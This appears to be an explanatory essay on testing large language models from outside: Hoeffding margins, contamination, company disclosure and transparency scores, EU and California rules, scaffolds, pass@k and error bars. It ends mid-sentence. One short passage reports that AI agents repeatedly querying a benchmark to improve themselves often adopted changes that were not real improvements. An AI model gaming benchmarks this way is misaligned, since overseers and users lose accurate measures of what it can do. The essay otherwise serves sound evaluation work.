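# Measuring what large language models can do from the outside, when their training data are unknown

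## What a tester outside the company can see

Black-box evaluation of a language model means giving it tasks and scoring its answers, without seeing its inner workings. Claims that one model is better than another, or that a model can or cannot do something dangerous, now rest largely on such tests. Most leading models are commercial services whose makers do not publish the training text, so outsiders have little other evidence. The statistics behind this testing are older than language models and provide a precise guarantee, but only under certain conditions, and an outsider cannot check the most important one.

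### Training, testing and benchmarks

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Its direct output is a list of probabilities, one for each entry in its vocabulary, as Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain in *Language Models*, a guide for non-specialists. Software draws a word from the list, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A model needs something like a fact about history to put a high probability on "1776" after a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence. A program that only continues text can therefore answer exam questions.

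A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers set them by training, in which an automatic procedure repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts every parameter to reduce the mismatch. The first stage, pre-training, uses trillions of words, many of them from the web. The next stage, post-training, uses material that costs more to collect, such as instructions paired with good responses, or people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. The company then offers the finished model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the company's servers and receive text back, while the weights stay on those servers.

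A held-out test consists of examples that the developers kept out of training. According to Serrano and colleagues, the cardinal rule of experiments in their field is that nobody may use the test data for any purpose before the final test. They compare a breach to a student getting hold of the final exam a few weeks early. Whatever the student intended, a high mark no longer shows that the student learned the material.

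A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that many people use to compare models. The reasoning, according to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), is that if the test conditions stay constant, differences in the results must come from the systems. MMLU, a well-known example, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

### Three levels of access

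How much a tester can do depends on the access the company gives. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some numbers from inside the model, typically the probability it assigned to each word. White-box access also lets the tester see the model's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes between input and output.

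If a model answers a question correctly seven times in ten, a black-box tester has to ask the question many times to find that out. A tester with grey-level access can read the figure directly from the word probabilities if the answer is one word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also places a few stronger tools at the grey level, including a limited view of activations and the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data. At the white level, it adds the ability to alter the model's internal states and to choose the objective of that further training.

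Terms for levels of access are not standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, uses "grey-box" for a business that runs another company's model and has the logs, prompts and records of tool use, but no access to the model's internals. Readers may need to check how a report defines the term.

Papers differ on whether training data belongs on this ladder. The forensics paper counts it as part of white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and documentation, and Charnock and colleagues also distinguish information about a model from access to it. The separation seems right, because a tester can have all of a model's weights without knowing what it was trained on. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model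 (one whose maker publishes them), but Saha and Choudhury (2025) observe in *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* that even for most of these models the exact division of the data is unknown, and the post-training data is usually private.

### The guarantee behind a held-out test

Say a test has $n$ items and each answer is either right or wrong. The measured error is the share of the $n$ items that the model gets wrong. The true error is the share it would get wrong over the whole task distribution, meaning the full supply of items of that kind, each with its own chance of turning up. Nobody can observe the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far the measured error is likely to stray from it. For a single model that the test items did not influence, the probability of a gap larger than $\epsilon$ is at most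 $2\exp(-2n\epsilon^2)$. Call that probability $\delta$, solve for $\epsilon$, and the margin is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured error lies within $\epsilon$ of the true error.

For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(40)$ is about 3.69. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.00184, and the square root of that is 0.043, a margin of 4.3 percentage points. If a model gets 30% of the items wrong, the tester can put its true error between 25.7% and 34.3%, using a method whose range contains the true error in at least 95 of every 100 such draws. The margin is 13.6 points for a test of 100 items and 1.1 points for a test as long as MMLU. A margin of 1 point requires about 18,400 items.

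The formula includes nothing about the model's size, design or training, which makes held-out testing attractive for a black box. If the conditions hold, a tester who knows nothing about how the model works gets the same margin as the engineer who built it.

Comparing many models widens the margin somewhat. In the textbook *Machine Learning*, Seldin (2025) imagines choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck and get picked. As long as nobody chose the models by looking at the test, replacing the 2 inside the logarithm with $2k$ corrects the margin for $k$ models. With 1,000 items, the margin that covers 100 models at once is 6.4 points, compared with 4.3 for one model.

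### Which conditions an outsider can check

The items must be independent draws from the distribution. Whoever assembled the test can check this, because they know how the items were chosen. The condition fails more often than one might think. For example, ten questions about one passage are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. The real margin is then wider than the formula gives. The inequality also requires scores that stay within fixed limits, which right-or-wrong marking ensures.

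The model also has to stay the same, which a black-box tester can only partly check. *Establishing Trustworthiness* (2023), a position paper on language-model evaluation, warns that closed models behind an API typically change over time. Rerunning some items a month later may reveal a change, but a matching score does not prove that the model is unchanged.

The remaining condition is that the test items played no part in building the model. Developers can break it without training on the test. They try a version, look at the test score, adjust, and try again, and each round lets a little information about the test influence their choices. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that this kind of reuse can easily fit a model to the held-out set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, gives an example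 in which $k$ programs answer yes-or-no questions at random, and the ones that happened to beat 50% on the test are combined by vote. On a test of $n$ items, the combined program beats chance by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, but it does no better than chance on new questions. If $k$ models are chosen without using the test, the error in their test scores grows only like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

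A fresh test for every round would restore the guarantee, but ten rounds with a margin of 4.3 points would take about 16,000 items in all, according to the formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019).

In practice, reusing test sets has done less harm than the worst case allows. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by the original procedures, and ran years' worth of published models on them. Every model scored substantially lower on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one, which would not be expected if they had been heavily fitted to the old test. Reuse may have done less harm partly because the models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates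 Test Set Overuse* (2019) derives much tighter bounds on the harm from reuse when models tend to make the same mistakes. It is less clear whether reuse does as little harm when development is automated. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports that when AI agents repeatedly query a fixed benchmark to improve themselves, they often adopt changes that were not real improvements. An outsider does not know how many times a company consulted a public benchmark before releasing a model.

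The condition can also fail through contamination, which is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in the training data. Testers outside the company cannot rule this out when the training text is secret and drawn from the whole web. With the old image benchmarks, researchers chose the training set and could look through it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that now that models train on huge crawls of the web, the people who run a test neither choose the training text nor know what was in it. Even if the text were public, its size would be a serious obstacle to checking it. Serrano and colleagues cite an estimate that one person would need thousands of years to read such a collection. Software can search it, but testers would need a copy of the text.

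A hypothetical model correctly answers 60% of a certain kind of question when it has not seen them before. It takes a test of 1,000 such questions, 200 of which were in its training text with their answers, and it reproduces all 200 answers. It also gets 60% of the other 800 right, or 480, for a total score of 68%. Contamination has inflated the score by 8 points, almost twice the 4.3-point margin, and a tester cannot detect this from the calculation. More questions would not help, because if a fifth of them were still leaked, a test of 100,000 would give the same 68% with a much narrower margin. Outsiders can look for statistical traces of leaked questions in a model's answers, but such traces are much weaker evidence than knowing that the questions were held out of the training data.

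Unequal exposure to the test material can also distort rankings, because a weaker model may score higher if it was better prepared. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that all are equally prepared. A tester with only black-box access cannot do this, because such access does not allow further training.

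### What "the same distribution" could mean

Suppose the test is perfectly clean. There is still the matter of what the true error is an error on.

In older machine learning, it was obvious how the training data, the test data and the program's eventual task were related. The United States Postal Service once released 9,298 images of handwritten digits, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Both sets came from one source, and the digits the program would later read from the mail came from much the same source.

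For a general-purpose model, the training text, the test items and users' actual requests come from three different sources. The inequality holds wherever the training text came from, as long as the test items come from the distribution the tester wants to draw a conclusion about. So the margin of 4.3 points is still correct for a language model on a clean test, but it applies to the error on *more questions from the same source*. When researchers have put together a set of exam questions by hand, it is hard to say what that source would be, because they chose the questions themselves and there is no stream of further questions with known frequencies.

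The textbook idea of generalization has a similar problem. Saha and Choudhury argue that it assumes the test measures the task the model was trained for, but language models are not trained for any specific task of the sort benchmarks contain. In practice, according to *Establishing Trustworthiness*, a benchmark result supports trust when people use the model for that same task, and the expected performance on other tasks is unclear. Even a small change in subject matter can make a difference. Serrano and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. "Runs for a long time" may well be a complaint about a film, but it is praise for an electric toothbrush.

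A tester could instead define the distribution as whatever users ask, then score the model's answers to a random sample of real requests. This gives the formula a definite distribution, but the tester needs access to the requests, and someone has to judge thousands of open-ended answers, for which *Establishing Trustworthiness* found no accepted protocol. The score would also average over poems, tax questions and computer code, so it would be of limited use to someone who only wants code.

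### Performance, capability and propensity

Where the guarantee holds, it applies to performance, which is how well a model did on given tasks under given settings. For example, "The model solved 870 of 1,000 multiplication problems, with this prompt and without a calculator" is a statement of performance.

Capability is what a model is able to do, such as multiplying three-digit numbers. Nobody observes it directly. The model with 870 correct answers might get only 600 if the prompt demanded an immediate answer with no working, even though its ability to multiply would be the same. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes possessing a capability from successfully manifesting it. Performance is evidence of capability, and the quality of that evidence depends on the test.

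A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as to guess when it does not know the answer to a question instead of admitting that it does not know. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical difference between propensities and capabilities. More capability raises the chance of success or leaves it unchanged, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak, so the chance of success is highest in a band somewhere in the middle. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious model takes the first and does worse than it could, and a reckless one takes the third and does worse still. In tests on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted success better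 than either alone.

A tester outside the company can easily mistake a model's tendencies for a lack of ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that can assign staff to tasks in the most productive way but makes poor assignments because it is biased about age or gender. A tester who only scores the assignments could conclude that the system lacks skill. Refusals are even harder to interpret. A model that declines to answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, have a trained tendency to refuse, or be following a system prompt, a set of instructions the company places ahead of the user's text. A tester with only black-box access sees the refusal but has to guess the reason. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can read the system prompt are better placed to tell a safety instruction from a missing capability.

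## Why testing from outside became the usual method

Machine-learning researchers began ranking systems by test scores in the 1980s, when test organisers usually supplied the training data too. They still rank systems this way, although the companies that build the leading models now choose the training data and rarely publish it.

### From shared data to secret data

Early AI researchers promised far more than they delivered. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for much of this early research. After disappointments and budget cuts, DARPA needed a way to tell whether a project was making progress, and in the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework. *AI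 and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA with developing the framework, which spread first in speech recognition and machine translation.

Under the framework, all entrants work on one narrowly defined problem with the same training data. The organisers keep a second set of examples secret, score every entry on it and publish the ranking. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends this arrangement to scientists because impartial third parties with the skill and incentive to avoid errors build the dataset and score the entries. The organisers know that nobody trained on the test examples. Because everyone had the same training data, a higher score points to a better method rather than more data.

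David Aha, then a graduate student, soon set up a looser version, the UCI repository. It offered datasets for download, each already split into a training part and a test part. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, splitting data was an old practice, but reusing the same split as a public benchmark was new. Anyone could download the test part, so the method relied on researchers not to train on it.

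The Common Task Framework published the training data and hid the test. With language models trained on the web, the practice is now nearly the reverse. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that developers often keep their training data private, while the people who design evaluations often publish the test questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was the turning point. Three years earlier, OpenAI had listed the datasets used to train GPT-3 and their proportions. For GPT-4 it disclosed only that the data included publicly available material, such as internet text, and material licensed from other companies. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the training method and the construction of the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale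 models". Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI said "We just teach it not to hallucinate" when asked how the company had reduced the model's false statements.

OpenAI did publish test results. GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and it got 86.4% on MMLU. OpenAI also searched its training data for the test questions, rescored each exam without the ones it found, and reported the lower of the two scores. It dropped its results on the BIG-bench benchmark after discovering that parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into the training set. Outsiders had reason to repeat these searches but could not. Zhang and colleagues cite a later check with problems from the programming site Codeforces, in which GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent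 ones. Along with the report, OpenAI released OpenAI Evals, free software for building and running benchmarks.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 kinds of information they might make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024.

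Much of that fall may come from changes in the index. Only 9 of the 100 criteria stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers reworked the other 36, making some stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained the model for. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, also lists four companies that entered for the first time, with scores of 32 (DeepSeek), 26 (Alibaba), 14 (xAI) and 14 (Midjourney). Based on the published changes, scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, and two of them rose. Some companies did withdraw information, though. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words) but not in 2025.

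The scores for training data are low whichever year you compare them with. Wan and colleagues use five criteria for the data's properties: its size, languages and subject matter, whether any third party can examine it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to rebuild it. Companies met 15% of these on average, and eight of the 13 met none. They scored higher, at 31%, on how they acquired the data.

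IBM is the exception. It scored 95 overall, the highest in the index's history, and met every criterion on training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that IBM is the only company that gives enough detail for outside researchers to replicate its training data, and the only one that lets outside parties such as auditors see it. But none of the 13 companies, including IBM, got the point for reporting train-test overlap, which is a measure of contamination.

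Zhang and colleagues checked whether the developers of 30 models had adequately accounted for overlap between training data and benchmarks, using results published before September 2024. They counted a model as adequate if its developer had released the training data, or had published overlap figures for its benchmarks with a clear description of the method. Nine models passed. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra and Apple's model) had published an analysis or had filtered out test material before training. The other 21 had published benchmark scores with no adequate account of overlap. Passing was fairly easy because the researchers did not judge the quality of a developer's method. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer passed in this study but did not earn the corresponding point in the 2025 index, which assessed newer models, although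 the two studies may have applied slightly different standards.

### Reasons for the secrecy

Companies mostly give competition as their reason for withholding information. Google told the index's researchers that details of its computing and architecture could reveal trade secrets, and that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in that data. Anthropic's entry repeats one sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 criteria.

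Wan and colleagues also point to copyright. A company that lists the books it trained on gives evidence to authors who might sue, and Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this motive from trade secrecy, because both lead a company to say nothing about its data. But copyright probably isn't the whole explanation, because companies met only 26% of the criteria on computing power, where disclosure wouldn't expose them to copyright claims.

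Developers often disclose little about training data even when they release a model's weights, so selling models only through an API does not explain the secrecy about data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download the weights of their models in the index, but the only thing any of them disclosed about the training data was its size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

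Some developers publish their training data. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo language models, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code. Together with IBM, they show that secrecy is a choice. Wan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because companies under much the same pressures score anywhere from 14 to 95. Disclosure may hurt some companies more than others. IBM sells to businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and it puts the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million. By outside estimates, the models that took the most computation come from the most secretive developers, who probably have more to lose.

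### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025). One of its lawyers, Nils Rauer, warned against using the template to demand "overly detailed information".

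According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the duty to publish a summary of training data began on August 2, 2025 for new models, and models already on the market have until August 2, 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to check compliance since August 2, 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission will not audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints. Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 published summaries and estimated that another 20 were overdue.

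California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material, and the period in which the developer collected them.

These summaries would give a tester limited help. If a summary lists a large code-sharing site among the main sources, a tester who finds a benchmark's answers in a file on that site still does not know whether the developer copied the file, or kept it when filtering the data before training. A tester needs to look up individual questions, and neither law provides for that. The collection period is more useful, because questions written after it ended cannot be in those datasets.

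### Why published data would not replace testing

OpenAI had the information about GPT-4 that it withheld from the public, but it still tested the model on dozens of exams and benchmarks. Even a developer with complete access cannot reliably work out from the data, the computation or the weights which tasks a model will be able to do.

OpenAI came closest with what it called predictable scaling. It trained small models by the same method as GPT-4 and measured their loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts the next word. It then fitted the curve

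$$L(C) = aC^b + c,$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is the loss that no amount of computation removes. Models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation were enough to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately.

But a buyer or a regulator wants to know about tasks, and a loss figure does not say whether a model can fix a program. OpenAI therefore tried to predict scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It found that, roughly,

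$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\right] = \alpha C^{-k}.$$

The left side is the negative of the average logarithm of the pass rate over a set of problems $P$. It is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. The constants $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive, so more computation brings the left side closer to zero. If $k$ were 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in computation would halve the left side, and a 25% pass rate on a problem would rise to about 50%.

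OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method also requires even the smallest models to solve each problem at least occasionally, because a pass rate close to zero is too hard to estimate. So it cannot predict when a larger model will first solve a kind of problem that all the smaller ones fail, which is often what people most want to know about a new model. On a reasoning task called Hindsight Neglect, scores had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". Prediction is even harder for outsiders, who have no set of smaller models trained in the same way.

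Developers cannot calculate a model's abilities from its weights. Engineers can sometimes prove that software will stay within certain limits, but this takes a detailed understanding of how it works. Burden and colleagues observe that this understanding is often lacking for general-purpose AI systems.

Another reason for testing is that people use the same language model for contracts, computer code, homework and medical questions, and no shared training set could represent all of these tasks. GPT-4 took the bar exam without specific training for it. Even if every company published its data, anyone who wanted to know how well a model drafts contracts would still have to give it contracts to draft.

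Publishing the training data would not fully settle whether test questions had leaked into them. Zhang and colleagues stress that overlap between training and test data is hard to measure and interpret even with access to the training data. The reading test SQuAD, for example, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. A model may have been trained on all the articles but none of the questions, and it is debatable how much that should cast doubt on its score. But with open training data, researchers can search for text that may have contributed to a particular answer, which they cannot do by testing from outside.

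The developers of OLMo and other fully open models still run benchmarks. People also want to know how these models compare with the ones most customers use. In the September 2026 ranking that Mozilla cites, the top four models were all closed. Someone choosing between an open model and a closed one needs a measure that works on both, and at present that means giving both models the same tasks.

Governments rely on such measures too. Burden and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act places extra duties, including further evaluations, on models found to have "high impact capabilities" using appropriate technical tools. Investors, journalists and the public also use published results to compare models, and some groups now combine many benchmarks into a single index for this purpose. Companies readily publish results because good scores help sell their products. Of the 13 companies in the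 transparency index, 12 published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to reproduce them.

People test models mainly because the tasks are varied and performance is hard to predict, so testing would be necessary even if every company were as open as IBM. The main effect of secrecy has been to make the results harder to trust.

### What outside testing does well

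Testing by results works regardless of how a system is built, an advantage that the founders of the Common Task Framework also valued. The GPT-4 Technical Report compares GPT-4 with specialised programs tuned for particular benchmarks. With at most a few dozen examples in its prompt, GPT-4 beat them on every benchmark except DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, where it scored 80.9 and the best specialised system scored 88.4. The exams also allow a rough comparison with people. Examining the systems' internals would not have produced any of these comparisons, because specialised programs, general models and people have no common parts to measure.

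A test can also cover the whole product. A chatbot combines the model with the company's system prompt, its safety filters and perhaps a search tool, any of which can change the answer. A tester who sends questions to the finished service measures their combined effect. In a similar test, OpenAI took 5,214 prompts that users had sent to its services, generated one answer to each with GPT-4 and one with GPT-3.5, and asked people to choose between them without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts.

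Most evaluation research is further from actual use than that. Burden and colleagues surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six traditions, which they call paradigms.

| Paradigm | What evaluators want to find out | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | How systems compare on a standard set of tasks | 57% |
| Exploratory | Whether a hypothesis about a system's behaviour holds up on specially designed tasks | 14% |
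| Construct-oriented | How much of an underlying ability a system's answers indicate | 12% |
| Evals | Whether a system has dangerous capabilities, or testers can provoke it into harmful behaviour | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Whether a system reliably stays within defined limits | 8% |
| Real-world impact | What changes when people use the system | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a few papers belong to two paradigms. These shares are only a rough guide to the field, because Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety and left out research on models' inner workings. Still, 72 of the papers were about benchmarks, and only four measured what happened when people used an AI system for real work.

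## How a set of answers becomes a score

To score a model on a benchmark, a tester has to pick a version of the model, write a prompt, supply tools, set limits, grade the answers and average the grades. Each of these choices can change the score, even if the model's weights stay the same.

### One evaluation from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, the model has to repair the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects to fix a real problem that someone reported. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently of their makers, describes the procedure on its methods page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

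The tester first chooses a model. One name can cover several dated versions, and many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much working they write out before answering.

Epoch AI's prompt contains the problem report and describes the project, the available tools and the number of tokens the model may use. It also includes an instruction not to change the project's tests. Without that instruction, a model might write a sensible repair that renames a function, and fail because the original tests use the old name.

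The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it over many steps. Epoch AI's standard scaffold is a loop in which the model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, then receives the result and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. The loop runs inside a virtual computer with no network access. Epoch AI also deletes each project's later history because it contains the human programmer's repair.

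The token budget is 2 million tokens of newly processed text, plus 20 million that the model rereads from a cache. A model that exceeds either limit has to submit whatever it has. This has only happened in unusual cases, such as a model getting stuck in a loop.

The grader is a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the repaired code behaves correctly. The score is the share of tasks that pass. Epoch AI averages over 484 tasks because 16 do not run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Such omissions probably make little difference, since Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would move one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. It also estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks are faulty.

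The resulting percentage describes how this version of the model did with this prompt, scaffold, budget and grader. Testers use "elicitation" to mean the prompts, tools and effort used to get a model's best performance.

### How far the settings move a score

The scaffold usually matters most. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, virtual computers and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Because it changed all three together, nobody can attribute the rise to any one of them. Anyone who compared an old score with a new one would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for an improvement in the model, and Epoch AI's main graph now leaves out the old scores.

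Prompts matter less on tests with a simple format. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. Four public software packages that run the test all word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

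On longer tasks, a single instruction can measurably change a model's score. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its programming agent, to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and usually at most 100 words in its final reply. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that engineers later removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one. On one evaluation, they found that the length instruction had lowered the scores of both models they tested by 3%.

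Scores can also depend on the API a tester uses to reach the model. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own API and the standard format that most services accept. The test was tau-bench, in which a second language model plays the user. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API.

A model that would have answered correctly can be marked wrong if its token limit is too low. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI had to drop the providers that allow fewer. Other providers cut replies off below their advertised limits. In one case the setting for reasoning effort was lost between an intermediary and the provider, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

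The grading method can affect the score. On a multiple-choice test, a short program usually searches the reply for a letter, and it can miss an answer in an unexpected form. For open-ended questions, testers often use a second language model as the grader. Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader model can have a sizable effect, but gives no figure. A guide from Open Evals, a team at the company Hugging Face, describes another way to mark multiple-choice questions, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. This method can credit a model with an answer it would not have written by itself, and it requires grey-box access, which most APIs do not give.

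Some published scores are reliable despite differences in settings. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for their top models with scores from its own runs and found no significant differences. Scores on tests that involve tools and many steps are harder to compare. Epoch AI recommends using one standard scaffold to compare models, and the best available product, such as Claude Code, to find out how much a leading model can do. Adapting the scaffold to each model could raise scores, but the tester may end up fitting the scaffold to the test.

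### Several attempts at one task

A model may fail a task on Monday and solve it on Tuesday, so testers often let it try each task several times. They then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Say the tester makes $n$ attempts, of which $c$ succeed, and then draws $k$ of the $n$ at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. So

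$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The same ten answers can score 30% or about 92%, depending on whether a report uses pass@1 or pass@5. If 3 of the 10 are correct, pass@1 is $1 - 7/10$, or 30%. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 answers, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the score is $1 - 21/252$, or about 92%.

The simpler calculation $1 - 0.7^5$, which gives 83%, would be correct if the model's true chance of success were exactly 30%, but the tester only has an estimate from ten attempts. If the true chance is 30%, ten attempts will sometimes produce one success and sometimes five. Over many such sets of ten, the simpler calculation averages 76%, while the formula above averages the correct 83%, although its result for a single task can be well off. For a whole benchmark, testers calculate pass@k for each task and take the average.

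Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@5 scores. A model that always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others has a pass@5 of 30%. One that succeeds in three of its ten attempts at every task has a pass@5 of 92%.

The higher figure is useful only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. A programmer can run five versions of a bug fix through the unit tests and keep one that passes. Someone who gets five different answers about a drug dose has no such check, and would care more about the chance that every attempt is right. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, the chance that two of them picked at random are both successes is 3 in 45, or about 7%.

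### Error bars and comparisons

The margin from Hoeffding's inequality holds for a test of any length, but it is wide. Most testers who publish error bars use the standard error, which is narrower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger supply that nobody has seen. If the answers are either right or wrong and the score is $\bar{s}$ on $n$ independent questions, then

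$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a score of 80% on 500 questions is the square root of $0.8 \times 0.2 / 500$, or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.5 points either way. Hoeffding's inequality would give 6.1 points for the same test. The margin based on the standard error is narrower because it uses the observed score and relies on an approximation that works well for large tests.

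Some of this error comes from which questions are in the test, and some from luck in the model's answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the error from luck. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four answers cut it by half, and unlimited answers would cut it by two thirds. For one-word answers, the word probabilities that come with grey-box access give the full reduction without repeated asking.

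Setting the temperature to zero also makes the answers repeatable, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce error. The model now always gets a true-or-false question right if it used to get it right 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to get it right 40% of the time. The differences between questions grow, and in Miller's example the total variance stays the same. Asking each question several times can no longer reduce that variance, because the model repeats the same answer.

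Questions that come in groups need a correction. Write $d_{ci}$ for the score on question $i$ of group $c$ minus the average score. Miller multiplies these differences together for each pair of questions in the same group, and the sum of the products goes into the corrected error:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i<j} d_{ci}\,d_{cj}.$$

The added term is positive when a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For one Anthropic model, the simple standard error on DROP was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, so DROP was about as precise as a test of 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correction nearly doubled the error. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction added only 10%.

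Comparing two models on the same questions allows a more precise result. If both models find the same questions hard, an unlucky selection of hard questions lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. The standard error of the difference is

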